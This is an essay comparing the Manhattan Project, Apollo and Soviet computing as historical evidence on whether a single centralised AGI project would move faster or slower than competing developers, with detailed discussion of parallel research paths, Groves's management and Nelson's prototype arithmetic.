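# The Manhattan Project, Apollo and Soviet computing as evidence on a single AGI project

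## The argument from past projects and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work. Competing private companies do most of the work towards it today, but some officials and researchers want a government, or several governments jointly, to take over that work. Large state projects of the twentieth century provide evidence both that a single authority in charge of AGI development would pull ahead of its rivals and that it would fall behind them.

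The most common comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime effort that built the atomic bomb. The Federation of American Scientists, a science-policy organisation, searched Google's collection of scanned books and found that phrases such as "a new Manhattan Project" were rare during the Cold War and spread only after the Soviet Union fell. Mowery, Nelson and Martin, in *Technology policy and global warming*, trace the same call in the climate debate, where one researcher asked for "a Climate Change Manhattan Project" as early as 1998. In AI, the idea reached Congress in November 2024, when an advisory commission recommended a programme on the Manhattan model. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) records that by February 2025 the US Energy Secretary was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

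### The cases

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946 under the US Army and tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945. NASA, the American space agency, landed astronauts on the Moon in July 1969 through its Apollo programme. The Soviet Union's state bomb project drew on spying inside the American one and tested a weapon in August 1949. The Soviet Union also had a Moon programme, but it never landed anyone.

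Soviet computing began with original designs around 1950. In the late 1960s the planners turned to the Unified System, or Ryad, a family of Soviet-bloc computers compatible with IBM's System/360. American computing also developed with public money, though many agencies spent it and many firms competed for it. Governments in other market economies also ran computing programmes, which help to separate the effects of state direction from those of a planned economy.

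### Two arguments from the same history

A concentrated project is an effort in which one authority controls most of the money, people and decisions devoted to a technical goal. Its opposite, decentralised competition, is development by several organisations that choose their own methods and can lose customers or funding to one another. With those two terms the optimistic argument runs:

1. Concentrated projects have reached hard technical goals fast. The Manhattan Project took about three years to produce a bomb, and Apollo reached the Moon eight years after Congress decided to fund it.
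2. AGI is a goal of that kind.
3. So a concentrated AGI project would reach AGI fast, and sooner than decentralised competition would.

The pessimistic argument has the same shape:

1. Concentrated direction has left a technology behind its decentralised rivals. The Soviet state directed its computer industry, and the industry fell so far behind the American one that it ended by copying it.
2. AGI is a goal of the kind that Soviet computing pursued.
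3. So a concentrated AGI project would fall behind decentralised rivals.

Both arguments generalise from a handful of cases, so neither is a proof. People remember the Manhattan Project and Apollo because they worked. The Soviet Moon programme also had a state behind it and aimed at a landing, but it failed. The optimist can therefore claim only that some concentrated projects succeed, and still has to explain which ones. The pessimist's difficulty is that the Soviet Union differed from the United States in much more than who directed its computer makers. For example, it had what economists call a soft budget constraint, meaning that everyone expected the state to rescue a failing project or firm, so nobody stopped the bad ones. A single American AGI project might or might not share that trait.

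Both historical premises can be true, since a single authority may be good at building a bomb but bad at running a computer industry. If both are true, the dispute is about which of these tasks developing AGI more closely resembles.

In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina argue that developing AGI is unlike building the bomb, and two of their five reasons bear directly on the optimist's second premise. One is that physicists had worked out the principles of nuclear fission before 1942, whereas nobody understands the principles of intelligence. The other is that the bomb was a constrained engineering problem (how to separate enough uranium-235, how to make plutonium detonate properly), and AGI does not break down into a similar list of problems. Because the bomb problem was so well defined, everyone on the project knew after the first test explosion that they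 had succeeded, but researchers do not agree on how they would recognise AGI.

The first of these reasons has weakened since Martin and Halina wrote in 2019. AI developers now have something closer to a recipe, because models improve in a fairly regular way with more computing power. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) describes current development as a matter of massive investment in chips, data centres and energy, which sounds more like a job for a state. The lack of a test is a harder objection to answer.

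### Five meanings of "centralised"

The word "centralised" covers five separate questions, which people on both sides treat as one. A project can be centralised in some of these respects and not in others.

- Who pays? One treasury may carry the whole cost, or public and private funders may share it.
- Who commands? One authority may be able to move staff, set deadlines and shut work down, or separate managements may each do this for their own part.
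- Who chooses the technical method? A single authority can bet on one method. It can also back parallel paths, meaning several methods at once towards the same result, because nobody knows which will work.
- Who may see the results? They may stay behind a fence, or go to other researchers, to firms and to the public.
- Who buys the product? A project has a single customer when one buyer, usually the government, decides by its acceptance alone whether the product succeeds. Otherwise many buyers decide, and some of them can go elsewhere.

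The federal government paid for Apollo and was its customer, and NASA ran it, so in those respects Apollo was as concentrated as the Manhattan Project. On access to information, the two were near opposites. Chessen and Martell contrast Apollo, which was public and civilian, with the Manhattan Project, which was classified and under military leadership. Even congressional leaders knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project when they gave the War Department what amounted to a blank cheque for it in February 1944, according to *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a comparison that the Congressional Research Service prepared for members of Congress.

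A project is concentrated when one body funds and directs it. Concentrated projects can still differ in how they choose methods, who has access to the results and how many buyers there are, and these differences affect what the Soviet case could teach. If Soviet computing fell behind because planners settled on too few designs, a single AGI project could protect itself by pursuing several approaches in parallel. This would help much less if the problem was that dissatisfied users had no other supplier, because a project with one owner and one buyer would have the same problem however many research teams it kept.

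### Narrow goals, open-ended goals and AGI

A narrow goal is a result that is fixed in advance and can be checked, such as a working bomb or a landing on the Moon. An open-ended goal, such as making computers that keep improving for many kinds of user, has no final result. This distinction draws heavily on *Public R&D and social challenges* (Foray, Mowery and Nelson, 2012), which observes that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each aimed at one particular capability and that reaching it signalled the end of the programme. The paper adds that the agency that paid for the technology was also its user. Both projects therefore combined a narrow goal with a single customer, and their success alone cannot show which of the two was responsible for it.

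Work on an open-ended goal proceeds differently. Mowery and colleagues compare the mainframe computers of the 1950s with this century's desktop machines. They point out that the first versions of an important technology are usually unreliable and expensive, and that a long series of small improvements makes them good. Part of that improvement comes from use. Buyers discover what fails and what else the machines might do, and the makers respond, which brings in more buyers. An authority that kept a technology to itself would lose much of this information, however good its engineers were.

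Stine's comparison offers a rough test of whether the kind of goal matters more than the amount of spending. After the 1973 oil crisis, the US government spent $118 billion on energy technology over 35 years, compared with $22 billion on the Manhattan Project and $98 billion on Apollo (all in 2008 dollars). The energy programmes received about $7 billion a year between 1975 and 1980, the same as Apollo's annual average, yet observers have generally thought them less successful than the bomb or the Moon landing. Stine emphasises two differences. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted (diverse sources, commercial viability, environmental protection), and private buyers, not the government, would decide whether to adopt the results. The comparison is only suggestive, because the energy programmes also took a smaller share of GDP at their peak (0.1%, against 0.4% for each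 of the other two) and responded to a mostly economic threat.

What kind of goal AGI is depends partly on how it is defined. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of how researchers use the comparison, defines AGI as AI with human-level cognitive abilities and uses "superintelligence" for anything beyond that. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in all cognitive areas. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the advisory commission gave Congress an even more demanding definition, under which AGI systems "would usurp the sharpest human minds at every task".

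A system might meet the first of these definitions years before it met the last, and no single test could show that a system can do "every task" in the way that the Trinity test showed that the atomic bomb worked. A government could make AGI a narrow goal by writing its own test, with a fixed list of tasks and a pass mark, but a system that passed might not be the one the government needed.

It is similarly uncertain who the customer would be. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* describes two pictures of AGI. In one, AGI is a single powerful oracle and army that carries out any task on command, and governments would fight to lock everyone else out of it. In the other, it is "intelligence on tap", an input that thousands of production processes each combine with different tools and local knowledge. The first picture implies a single customer, while the second implies as many as electricity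 has. Chessen and Martell lean towards the second, saying that AGI will be more like a general-purpose technology than a wonder weapon. Both pictures could be right about different uses of the same system, with an army as one buyer among many.

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A national AGI project is a government-led effort to merge or direct one country's frontier AI development. An international AGI project is one that several states would govern jointly, usually in place of separate national or private projects.

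### Why the answer matters

One project might gain a lead that nobody could close if concentration makes AGI development faster. If concentration makes it slower, merging one country's frontier developers could let another country take the lead, and several projects would probably stay close together in the meantime.

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, considers how merging Western projects could affect their lead over China. Pooling the computing power of all Western developers should speed up the merged project, but bureaucracy and a loss of innovation might slow it down. China might also respond by centralising its own work, so the lead could stay the same or shrink even if the American project became faster.

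The note does not spell out that pooling and innovation also work on different timescales. Pooling hardware moves a project forward once, while reduced innovation slows its progress every year. In a hypothetical case, a merger puts a project six months further ahead of its rivals, but afterwards it makes only nine months of progress for every twelve that they make. It then loses three months a year, so the gain from the merger is gone after two years. Whether that would matter depends on how near AGI was when the merger took place. The Manhattan Project lasted five years, so it is the better guide to a short race, while Soviet computing lasted decades and is the better guide to a long one.

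AI systems may come to do AI research themselves, which complicates this and has no counterpart in either case. Once they can, even a brief lead at the right moment could become permanent, because the leading project might improve its systems so quickly that its rivals could never catch up. Forethought calls this a decisive strategic advantage and thinks it would in effect give that project all power. Forethought also thinks governments could prevent this, for instance by requiring the leader to sell somewhat weaker models to its competitors.

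Speed is only one reason people might want a single project, and some of them want development to go slower. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a later slowdown or halt might be simpler with fewer developers to coordinate. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but asks what a project would need if it did. Her priorities include finding out how hard it is to make very capable AI behave as its makers intend, and remaining free to stop if it looks too hard. She also cites a finding from the research organisation RAND that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Someone who cares mainly about these things could accept a slower project, as long as no rival overtook it.

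Centralising has drawbacks besides slowness. Forethought tentatively judges that it would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power in one project closely tied to one government. Speed plays little part in its reasoning.

The Manhattan Project is a much less encouraging precedent for these other aims than for speed. Soviet spies infiltrated it despite its single military authority and severe secrecy; *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites Toby Ord, who documented in 2022 how they undermined its security. The people who understood the weapon best also did not decide how it was used. The government used the bomb despite the Franck Report, which Martin and Halina recall. In that report, a group of physicists at the University of Chicago urged the government not to use the bomb militarily and predicted much of the arms race that followed.

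## One authority and several methods in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project had one source of money and, from September 1942, one commander. But for most of the project, nobody working on it knew which method would produce a bomb, and its managers paid for several at once. A project could have a single authority without trying several methods, or the reverse, so the evidence for each should be considered separately.

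### What physicists knew in 1942

An atomic bomb depends on fission. When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and more neutrons that can split other nuclei. If each fission causes more than one further fission on average, this chain reaction grows. Physicists had published the main facts before the war, and by early 1942 they were fairly sure that a chain reaction was possible in principle. Enrico Fermi's group in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction on 2 December 1942, in a stack of graphite and uranium that ran at half a watt.

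Of the two main kinds (isotopes) of uranium, only uranium-235 would work in a bomb, and it makes up just 0.72% of the natural metal. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical and only slightly heavier, so any method of separating the two has to use that small difference in mass. The alternative was plutonium, a man-made element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a reactor (then called a "pile"). Chemists can separate plutonium from uranium because it is a different element, but in August 1942 they had only a microscopic pure sample to study.

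Nobody knew how much of either material a bomb would need. In November 1941 an American review committee estimated between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. Eleven months later General Leslie Groves, the project's new commander, asked the Chicago scientists how accurate their current estimate was. He expected an error of 25 or 50 percent, but they told him it was right to within a factor of ten. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, quotes Groves's complaint that he was like a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. Without knowing how much material a bomb needed, he could not decide how large the factories should be.

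Martin and Halina are therefore right that the principles of fission were known before the project began. Their description of the rest as a constrained engineering problem fits 1945 better than 1942, when several of the processes the project came to rely on existed only in the laboratory or not at all.

### One paymaster and one commander

The American effort started slowly. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), an official history, the government's first funding was $6,000 in February 1940, and university laboratories did most of the early work with money from private foundations. That changed in July 1941, when a British committee, codenamed MAUD, estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Vannevar Bush, who directed the government's wartime research office, took these findings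 to President Roosevelt in October. From then on, a handful of people settled policy: Bush, his deputy James Conant, the Vice President, the Secretary of War and the Army's chief of staff.

In 1942 Bush handed engineering and construction to the Army. At first the Army and the scientists' committee ran as parallel units, and nobody had the authority to settle their disagreements. Colonel James Marshall, the first officer in charge, put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. In September the Army put Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. Within two days he had moved to buy the site and had secured a higher priority for scarce materials.

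This is probably the best evidence in the project's history that a single command sped up the work, since the scientists, the Army and the task all stayed the same. But the commander also changed, and Groves was unusually forceful, so someone like Marshall might have kept waiting even with the same powers.

Because Congress did not know about the project, Groves never had to explain in public why he was building several enormous factories to do one job. According to the Department of Energy, the overwhelming advantage of secrecy was that it let him make decisions with little regard for ordinary peacetime politics. A civilian project that copied his methods would have to defend them publicly.

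On technical questions Groves usually set deadlines and left the answer to others. In October 1942 he found the Chicago laboratory undecided between rival reactor designs. He gave the scientists a week to decide, and told them that a wrong decision was better than none and that they should pursue more than one design if none stood out. The Army also planned to run Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico, as a military post with its physicists in uniform, but Groves gave way when several physicists whom its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, wanted to recruit would not accept that. Groves and Conant promised in writing that the laboratory would stay civilian through 1943, and the Army never militarised it. Oppenheimer supervised the science while the Army provided security.

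### The routes to bomb material

In May 1942 the scientists' committee reviewed the ways of making bomb material and could not pick the best one. It recommended pushing four of them to the pilot-plant stage as fast as possible, whatever the cost. Conant, who counted five methods, had warned Bush that if they dropped any at that stage, they "may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously". He thought the methods looked equally promising, but that one might deliver six months or a year before another.

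Gaseous diffusion works because lighter molecules pass through a porous barrier slightly more readily than heavier ones. Engineers turn uranium into a gas and pump it through a long series of barriers. The theory was simple, but each barrier had to resist the corrosive gas and contain millions of microscopic holes per square inch, and nobody knew how to make one. By November 1942 the Columbia University group in charge had not produced any enriched uranium (uranium with a raised share of uranium-235).

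The electromagnetic method sends a stream of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter atoms more, so the lighter and heavier atoms land in different collectors. In 1940 a single machine would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram. Ernest Lawrence, at Berkeley, scaled up the process with the giant magnets of his cyclotrons. The method strongly appealed to people in a hurry because each machine yielded some enriched uranium as soon as it ran, whereas a gaseous diffusion plant would yield none until the whole cascade worked.

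A centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules gather at the wall. Much of the early money for separation went to this method, but Westinghouse's trial machines kept breaking under severe vibration, and engineers estimated that a plant would need tens of thousands of centrifuges. On 12 November 1942 the committee that supervised Groves cancelled the project. Scherer (2011) points out in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that the centrifuge later became the preferred method of poorer countries seeking enriched uranium, so the idea was sound but wasn't ready in time for this war.

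Liquid thermal diffusion uses tall vertical pipes with a hot wall and a cold one. The lighter isotope drifts towards the hot wall and rises, so slightly enriched uranium collects at the top. The government's uranium committee briefly considered this method in 1940 and decided against it. Philip Abelson, the physicist developing it, moved to the Naval Research Laboratory, which was interested in atomic power for submarines. Roosevelt had ordered that the Army run the bomb programme and the Navy stay out of its deliberations, so Abelson continued his work outside the project.

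The plutonium route required reactors to make the new element and chemical plants to extract it, and the managers kept further alternatives open for both. Designers worked on reactors cooled by helium, by water and by liquid metal. DuPont, the chemical company that was to build the plant, at first preferred helium, but in February 1943 its coordinator, Crawford Greenewalt, concluded that the Chicago scientists' water-cooled design was better than DuPont's own. The chemists pursued four ways of extracting plutonium and settled on one that used bismuth phosphate. A pilot plant showed that bismuth phosphate did not suit the last concentration step, so the Hanford plant in Washington State used lanthanum fluoride, the chemists' second choice, for that step.

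Expert opinion about these routes changed too often for anyone to make a good choice in advance. In 1940, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Plant*, gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge looked most likely to work on a large scale. In 1941 the MAUD committee recommended gaseous diffusion alone and dismissed the other methods, including plutonium. By the autumn of 1942 Lawrence's electromagnetic method had taken the lead, and the scientists' committee considered relying on it alone until Conant talked them out of it. Weeks later a review committee under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer, put gaseous diffusion first again and wanted only a small electromagnetic plant. By the summer of 1944 even the British had given up on gaseous diffusion.

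On 28 December 1942, Roosevelt approved a plan to build full-scale plants for gaseous diffusion and plutonium, and an electromagnetic plant whose size was a compromise between Conant and Lewis.

### From rival plants to one production line

All of the plants ran into trouble. At Y-12, the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the machines stood in large ovals called racetracks. Groves shut down the first racetrack in December 1943 because rust and sediment in the cooling oil had shorted its magnet coils. By the end of February 1944, the second had made about 200 grams of uranium that was 12% uranium-235, well short of what a weapon needed. K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant nearby, still had no usable barrier.

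The solution was to use the processes in sequence instead of choosing among them. Each process raises the share of uranium-235 in the uranium, so the product of one plant can be the raw material of the next. In late summer 1943 the managers had already dropped the upper part of K-25's cascade, which was the most troublesome, and decided that the plant would only partly enrich uranium, as feed for Y-12. In spring 1944 Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that Abelson's process, which could not enrich uranium very far alone, might also provide slightly enriched feed. Groves gave an engineering firm ninety days to bring a plant with 2,142 columns into operation, although Abelson's plant had only about a hundred. The new plant, S-50, took its steam from the power station that K-25 was not yet ready to use.

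Even slightly richer feed helped because Y-12 could process only a limited amount of uranium a day. The K-25 Atomic History Center's *Power House Area / S-50* records that K-25 was producing uranium enriched to 1.1% uranium-235 by April 1945. That is about 50% more uranium-235 than the 0.72% in natural uranium, so the same machines could collect roughly 50% more in a day. From April, all of S-50's output went to K-25, and K-25 fed Y-12, which enriched the uranium to weapon grade. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium produced this way.

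Most earlier writers on parallel paths, including economists who used the Manhattan Project as their example, had imagined managers backing several methods and then picking the winner. Lenfle found that the project's managers also combined methods, moved people and money between them, and added one that their predecessors had rejected. He thinks using thermal diffusion, and later gaseous diffusion, to feed Y-12 "very probably saved the uranium path to the bomb".

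Lenfle dates the change to a crisis in the summer of 1944 and treats the two years before it as a pure race. This oversimplifies, since the project had already decided about a year earlier to make K-25 a feeder for Y-12. His explanation of why the combination worked is more persuasive. The uranium plants exchanged only uranium, so engineers could reorder them without redesigning each one from scratch. Plutonium could not join the chain, so the project had to complete that route separately or abandon it.

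### The failure of the plutonium gun

Los Alamos worked on more than one bomb design from its opening in spring 1943. The simplest was a gun that would fire one piece of bomb material into another to exceed the critical mass, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction. The laboratory gave the gun first priority and concentrated on a plutonium version, expecting that a uranium version would need only minor changes. A small group under Seth Neddermeyer worked on implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium would squeeze it until it became critical. A still smaller group studied the hydrogen bomb, which nobody expected to finish during the war.

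Implosion attracted little attention until late 1943, when the mathematician John von Neumann visited and argued that a faster, more violent squeeze would need less plutonium and tolerate more impurities. Oppenheimer then assigned George Kistiakowsky, an explosives expert, to develop the method.

The gun had a weakness that the laboratory could not measure until it had plutonium from a reactor. Some plutonium nuclei split spontaneously and release neutrons, which can start the reaction while the two pieces are still approaching each other, so that they melt before they meet. The first plutonium samples were tiny and came from a cyclotron. In April 1944 Los Alamos received plutonium from the experimental reactor at Oak Ridge. Its rate of spontaneous fission was five times higher, because long exposure in a reactor turns some of the plutonium-239 into plutonium-240. No gun could bring the pieces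 together fast enough, so on 17 July the project's leaders decided to stop work on the plutonium gun.

This left them with a bomb design that suited uranium, which they could barely produce, and no design for the plutonium that the huge works under construction at Hanford would make. In about two weeks Oppenheimer moved most of the laboratory to implosion and set up one new division to design the device and another to work on the explosives. The day after the decision he wrote to Groves that the measurements were new and might be mistaken, so the laboratory should be able to resume the gun work at any point in the next month without losing more than a month.

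*Experimenting in the Unknown*, Gillier's summary of a later study with Lenfle, explains that nobody had a theory of how an implosion weapon would behave, so researchers began by setting off charges and seeing what happened. The results suggested hypotheses, which led to new tests alongside new calculations. The hardest requirement was symmetry, because a lopsided squeeze would not set off the chain reaction. The laboratory froze the design around the end of February 1945 and tested it in the desert on 16 July. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki in August was of this type.

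Both features of the project contributed to the rescue. Neddermeyer's group had started work on implosion before anyone needed it, and a single director could then reassign hundreds of people without negotiating with anyone responsible for the older design. Lenfle goes further and calls a powerful management structure over the whole project indispensable to this way of working, but one success under such a structure cannot show that a looser one would have failed. The project does show that an organisation under central command can abandon its first choice, at least when the evidence is stark and in wartime.

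### Contractors and cost

Groves's organisation awarded contracts, bought land, built towns and set schedules, but private firms designed, built and ran most of the plants. Stone & Webster built Y-12 with equipment from Westinghouse, General Electric and Allis-Chalmers, and Tennessee Eastman, a chemical company, operated it. Union Carbide ran K-25. Having been accused of profiteering after the First World War, DuPont designed, built and operated the plutonium works for its costs plus one dollar. It also gave the government all its patents. The University of California supplied Los Alamos with staff and materials.

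The project needed these firms' independent judgement. DuPont's engineers gave the first large Hanford reactor many more fuel tubes than the Chicago physicists thought necessary, despite objections from some scientists who complained about the company's caution. The reactor started in September 1944 and shut itself down within two days, because a form of xenon produced by fission was absorbing neutrons faster than the reactor could make them. The engineers loaded the spare tubes to raise the power enough to overcome the effect, which they could not have done with the physicists' original number of tubes.

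The Manhattan Project concentrated authority over a single task, but it relied on an economy that it had not organised. DuPont, Westinghouse and the other contractors had learned to run chemical and electrical works by selling to ordinary customers for decades before Groves called on them. A state that wanted to repeat the project without such firms would first have to develop those skills.

The Manhattan Project cost about fifteen times its original estimate. Stine reports an estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944 and an eventual cost of $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946. By mid-1944 the project was spending $100 million a month, and K-25 alone cost $500 million. Some of the overrun came from pursuing several methods at once. Some came from skipping pilot plants, which left engineers to find and repair faults in full-sized factories, and some from early estimates made with little knowledge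 of the work. The published totals do not show how much each contributed.

The schedule slipped too, though by much less. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that a bomb was possible in 1944, and in December he moved the date to the first half of 1945. The first bomb was ready in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

### The German programme

Fear of a German bomb was the main reason for the hurry. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in late 1938, and the MAUD report reminded the Americans that much of Berlin's Kaiser Wilhelm Institute had turned to uranium work in the spring of 1940. But the German effort stayed small. The army's ordnance office ran it until early 1942, when the office concluded that a weapon would not arrive in time to affect the war and gave up control. Several institutes carried on separately. Two groups trying to build a reactor, under Werner Heisenberg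 and Kurt Diebner, competed for scarce uranium and heavy water (a substance that slows neutrons), and Allied attacks on the Norwegian plant that made the heavy water left both short of it. Neither group achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, and Germany never built factories for bomb material on anything like the American scale.

Historians disagree about the reason. Thomas Powers, in *Heisenberg's War*, argued that Heisenberg deliberately held the work back. Paul Lawrence Rose argued that Heisenberg would have built a bomb if he could, but misunderstood the physics and greatly overestimated how much uranium-235 it needed. Mark Walker puts less weight on Heisenberg. In his account, German officials and scientists made a reasonable judgement in 1942 that a bomb would demand a vast industrial effort and could not be ready before the war was decided.

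If Walker is right, the German authorities decided against a large effort, and the small one that remained could stay dispersed because nobody had set it a deadline. On that account, the contrast with the Manhattan Project does not show that a concentrated project beat a dispersed one. Merging Heisenberg's group with Diebner's would have saved some heavy water, but it would not have given Germany a plant on the scale of Oak Ridge. The German institutes were also not an example of decentralised competition in the sense used here, because they drew on the same wartime state for money and materials and had no customers to lose.

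### Why several methods can cost less than one

The economist Richard Nelson, then at RAND, showed in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) that paying for several methods need not be wasteful, even when only one needs to work. He recommended parallel projects most clearly where the technical advance is large, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

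Scherer sets out the numerical example that Nelson published two years later. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft. It can build a prototype of any design for $10 million in 20 months, and it learns whether the design is good or bad only after building the prototype. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish. A bad one also works in the end, but it needs $100 million and 50 months. Each design has a 0.4 chance of being good.

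With one design, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = 90. The expected time in months is 20 + (0.4 × 20) + (0.6 × 50) = 58.

With two prototypes at once, the air force has to finish a bad design only if both are bad, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The expected cost in millions of dollars is 20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = 88, and the expected time is 20 + (0.64 × 20) + (0.36 × 50) = 50.8. The second prototype costs $10 million but saves an average of $12 million in later development, so two designs are quicker and cheaper on average than one.

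Each further prototype saves less than the one before, because the chance that all the earlier ones are bad is already smaller. For *n* prototypes at once, the expected cost is 50 + 10*n* + (50 × 0.6ⁿ) and the expected time is 40 + (30 × 0.6ⁿ). A third prototype brings the expected cost back up to $90.8 million but saves another four months. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost of delay, which Nelson supposed was $1 million a month for the air force.

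| Strategy | Expected cost ($ million) | Expected time (months) | Cost including delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design | 90.0 | 58.0 | 148.0 |
| Two at once | 88.0 | 50.8 | 138.8 |
| Three at once | 90.8 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| Four at once | 96.5 | 43.9 | 140.4 |
| Up to three, one after another | 80.4 | 65.7 | 146.1 |

Three designs are best on that assumption. If a month of delay cost more than about $2.2 million, four would be better than three.

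The last row shows Scherer's objection. Nelson compared only strategies in which the air force builds all its prototypes at the same time. It could instead build one, finish it if it is good, and otherwise drop it and try another, accepting the third whatever its quality. This gives the same 78% chance of ending with a good design as building three at once, and the same expected cost of finishing the chosen design. But the air force builds an average of 1.96 prototypes instead of three, which saves $10.4 million and takes 19.2 months longer. Trying designs in turn is therefore better only if a month's delay costs less than about half a million dollars.

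Scherer's later calculations support combining parallel and sequential attempts. He considered research in which each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and found that spreading the attempts over two periods was much more profitable than making them all at once, while a third or fourth period added little. The case for sequential attempts is stronger when researchers can learn from failures. It makes sense to fund more attempts in total when the result is more valuable or each attempt is less likely to succeed.

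The Manhattan Project is an extreme case by these standards. Groves held that time was worth more than money, so he ruled out trying the methods one at a time. But Nelson's condition that prototypes be cheap did not hold. In his example, the air force sees prototypes of several aircraft and finishes only one. Groves could not wait for that kind of evidence, so he built full-scale plants for three rival methods before knowing whether any would work. Only the prospect of very great harm from delay could justify this, and a project with no war behind it would have trouble showing that its own delays would be as harmful.

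### Several methods or several owners

Nelson took his analysis as a reason to be "wary in damning the wastefulness of independent and competitive efforts". According to Lenfle, he and his colleagues at RAND were criticising Air Force research that they thought was too centralised. But the calculations in the example depend on the number of designs, not on who owns them, so the results are the same whether one agency pays three teams or three companies each back a design of their own. Scherer says that either an agency or a market can follow the strategy. The model therefore supports funding rival teams within a single project, and is not an argument against a single project that does so.

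The arithmetic also assumes the designs succeed or fail independently. Scherer warns that one organisation may favour the same broad technical approach in all its attempts. Suppose the three aircraft designs were so alike that they were either all good or all bad. The air force would then spend $110 million on average and wait 58 months, which is $20 million more than with a single design and no faster. Separate owners might be less likely to overlook the same flaw, although companies copy one another too.

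The Manhattan Project offers some evidence for and against a single project. Because one authority controlled all the uranium plants, Groves could turn competitors into suppliers of one another as soon as that looked useful. Separate companies could also have traded uranium, but only after agreeing on terms, and each would have had reason to hope that its own process would win outright. The project also kept some of the benefits of rivalry, since Berkeley, Columbia and Chicago competed hard for Groves's favour before the decisions of November 1942.

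Thermal diffusion is evidence against relying on a single authority. The uranium committee turned it down in 1940, and in 1942 Bush and Conant judged that it would take too long to matter. Bush did encourage the Navy to spend more on it in January 1943, but the bomb project gave it no direct support, and Groves was out of touch with its progress when Oppenheimer wrote to him about it. The method was available in 1944 because the Navy, which had its own budget and its own reasons for wanting enriched uranium, had kept developing it. The Navy and the bomb project belonged to the same government, so this is weak evidence for private competition. It is stronger evidence for having more than one organisation that can fund methods another has rejected, which matters most when no deadline forces a single funder to reconsider, as in the decades of Soviet computing.

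## A checkable goal and a single customer in Apollo

Apollo had a public deadline in peacetime, whereas Groves had worked in secret towards a deadline set by the war. On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely to Earth before the end of the decade. NASA would be both developer and customer, and everyone would be able to see whether it had succeeded.

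At the time, NASA's only human spaceflight had been Alan Shepard's fifteen-minute suborbital flight three weeks earlier. *Enchanted Rendezvous* (Hansen, 1995) describes how Robert Gilruth, who led the group responsible for the spacecraft, heard Kennedy's speech over an aeroplane's radio and was aghast. He wanted a lunar landing, but with time to work through the difficulties.

### What the goal settled

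Kennedy's deadline immediately ended an argument at NASA over whether to build a space station before going to the Moon. Most people there had thought the next step was a station in Earth orbit, from which crews would later leave for the Moon. A NASA committee had recommended building a station first in 1959, although two of its members wanted to go straight to the Moon. The deadline left less than nine years, and a station would have delayed the landing.

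Stine lists five official goals for Apollo, including achieving pre-eminence in space and establishing technology for other national interests there. Only the Moon landing had a date and an obvious test, so engineers could use it to choose between designs. Pre-eminence would not have helped them choose, because almost any design could be said to serve it.

NASA's leaders still disagreed about how much of the agency's other work to give up for the goal. Brainerd Holmes, the head of human spaceflight, wanted nearly all of the agency's resources for the Moon. James Webb, NASA's administrator, preferred a balanced programme that also covered weather satellites, communications and deep space. Kennedy sided with Webb, and Holmes left in mid-1963.

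### Lunar orbit rendezvous

NASA considered three main ways of reaching the Moon:

- In direct ascent, one enormous rocket would send up a ship that landed whole and flew home. This required a rocket called Nova, far larger than the Saturn V that NASA eventually used.
- In Earth orbit rendezvous, two Saturn V rockets would launch the ship and its fuel separately. The two loads would meet near Earth, and the whole ship would then land on the Moon.
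- In lunar orbit rendezvous, one Saturn V would launch everything. The main ship would wait in orbit around the Moon while a small lander went down and came back.

The third option saved weight because the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home stayed in lunar orbit. In early 1960 William Michael, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre in Virginia, calculated that this could save 50% or more of the mission's total weight.

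A rough calculation shows why. Descending from lunar orbit takes a change in speed of about 2 kilometres per second, and so does climbing back. If the engine's exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres per second, the rocket equation gives a ratio of starting mass to final mass of e^(4/3), or about 3.8, so each kilogram that makes the round trip needs about 2.8 kilograms of propellant. Apollo's crews returned to Earth in a cabin that weighed more than five tonnes, so leaving it in orbit saved about fifteen tonnes of propellant, even before counting the fuel for the journey home.

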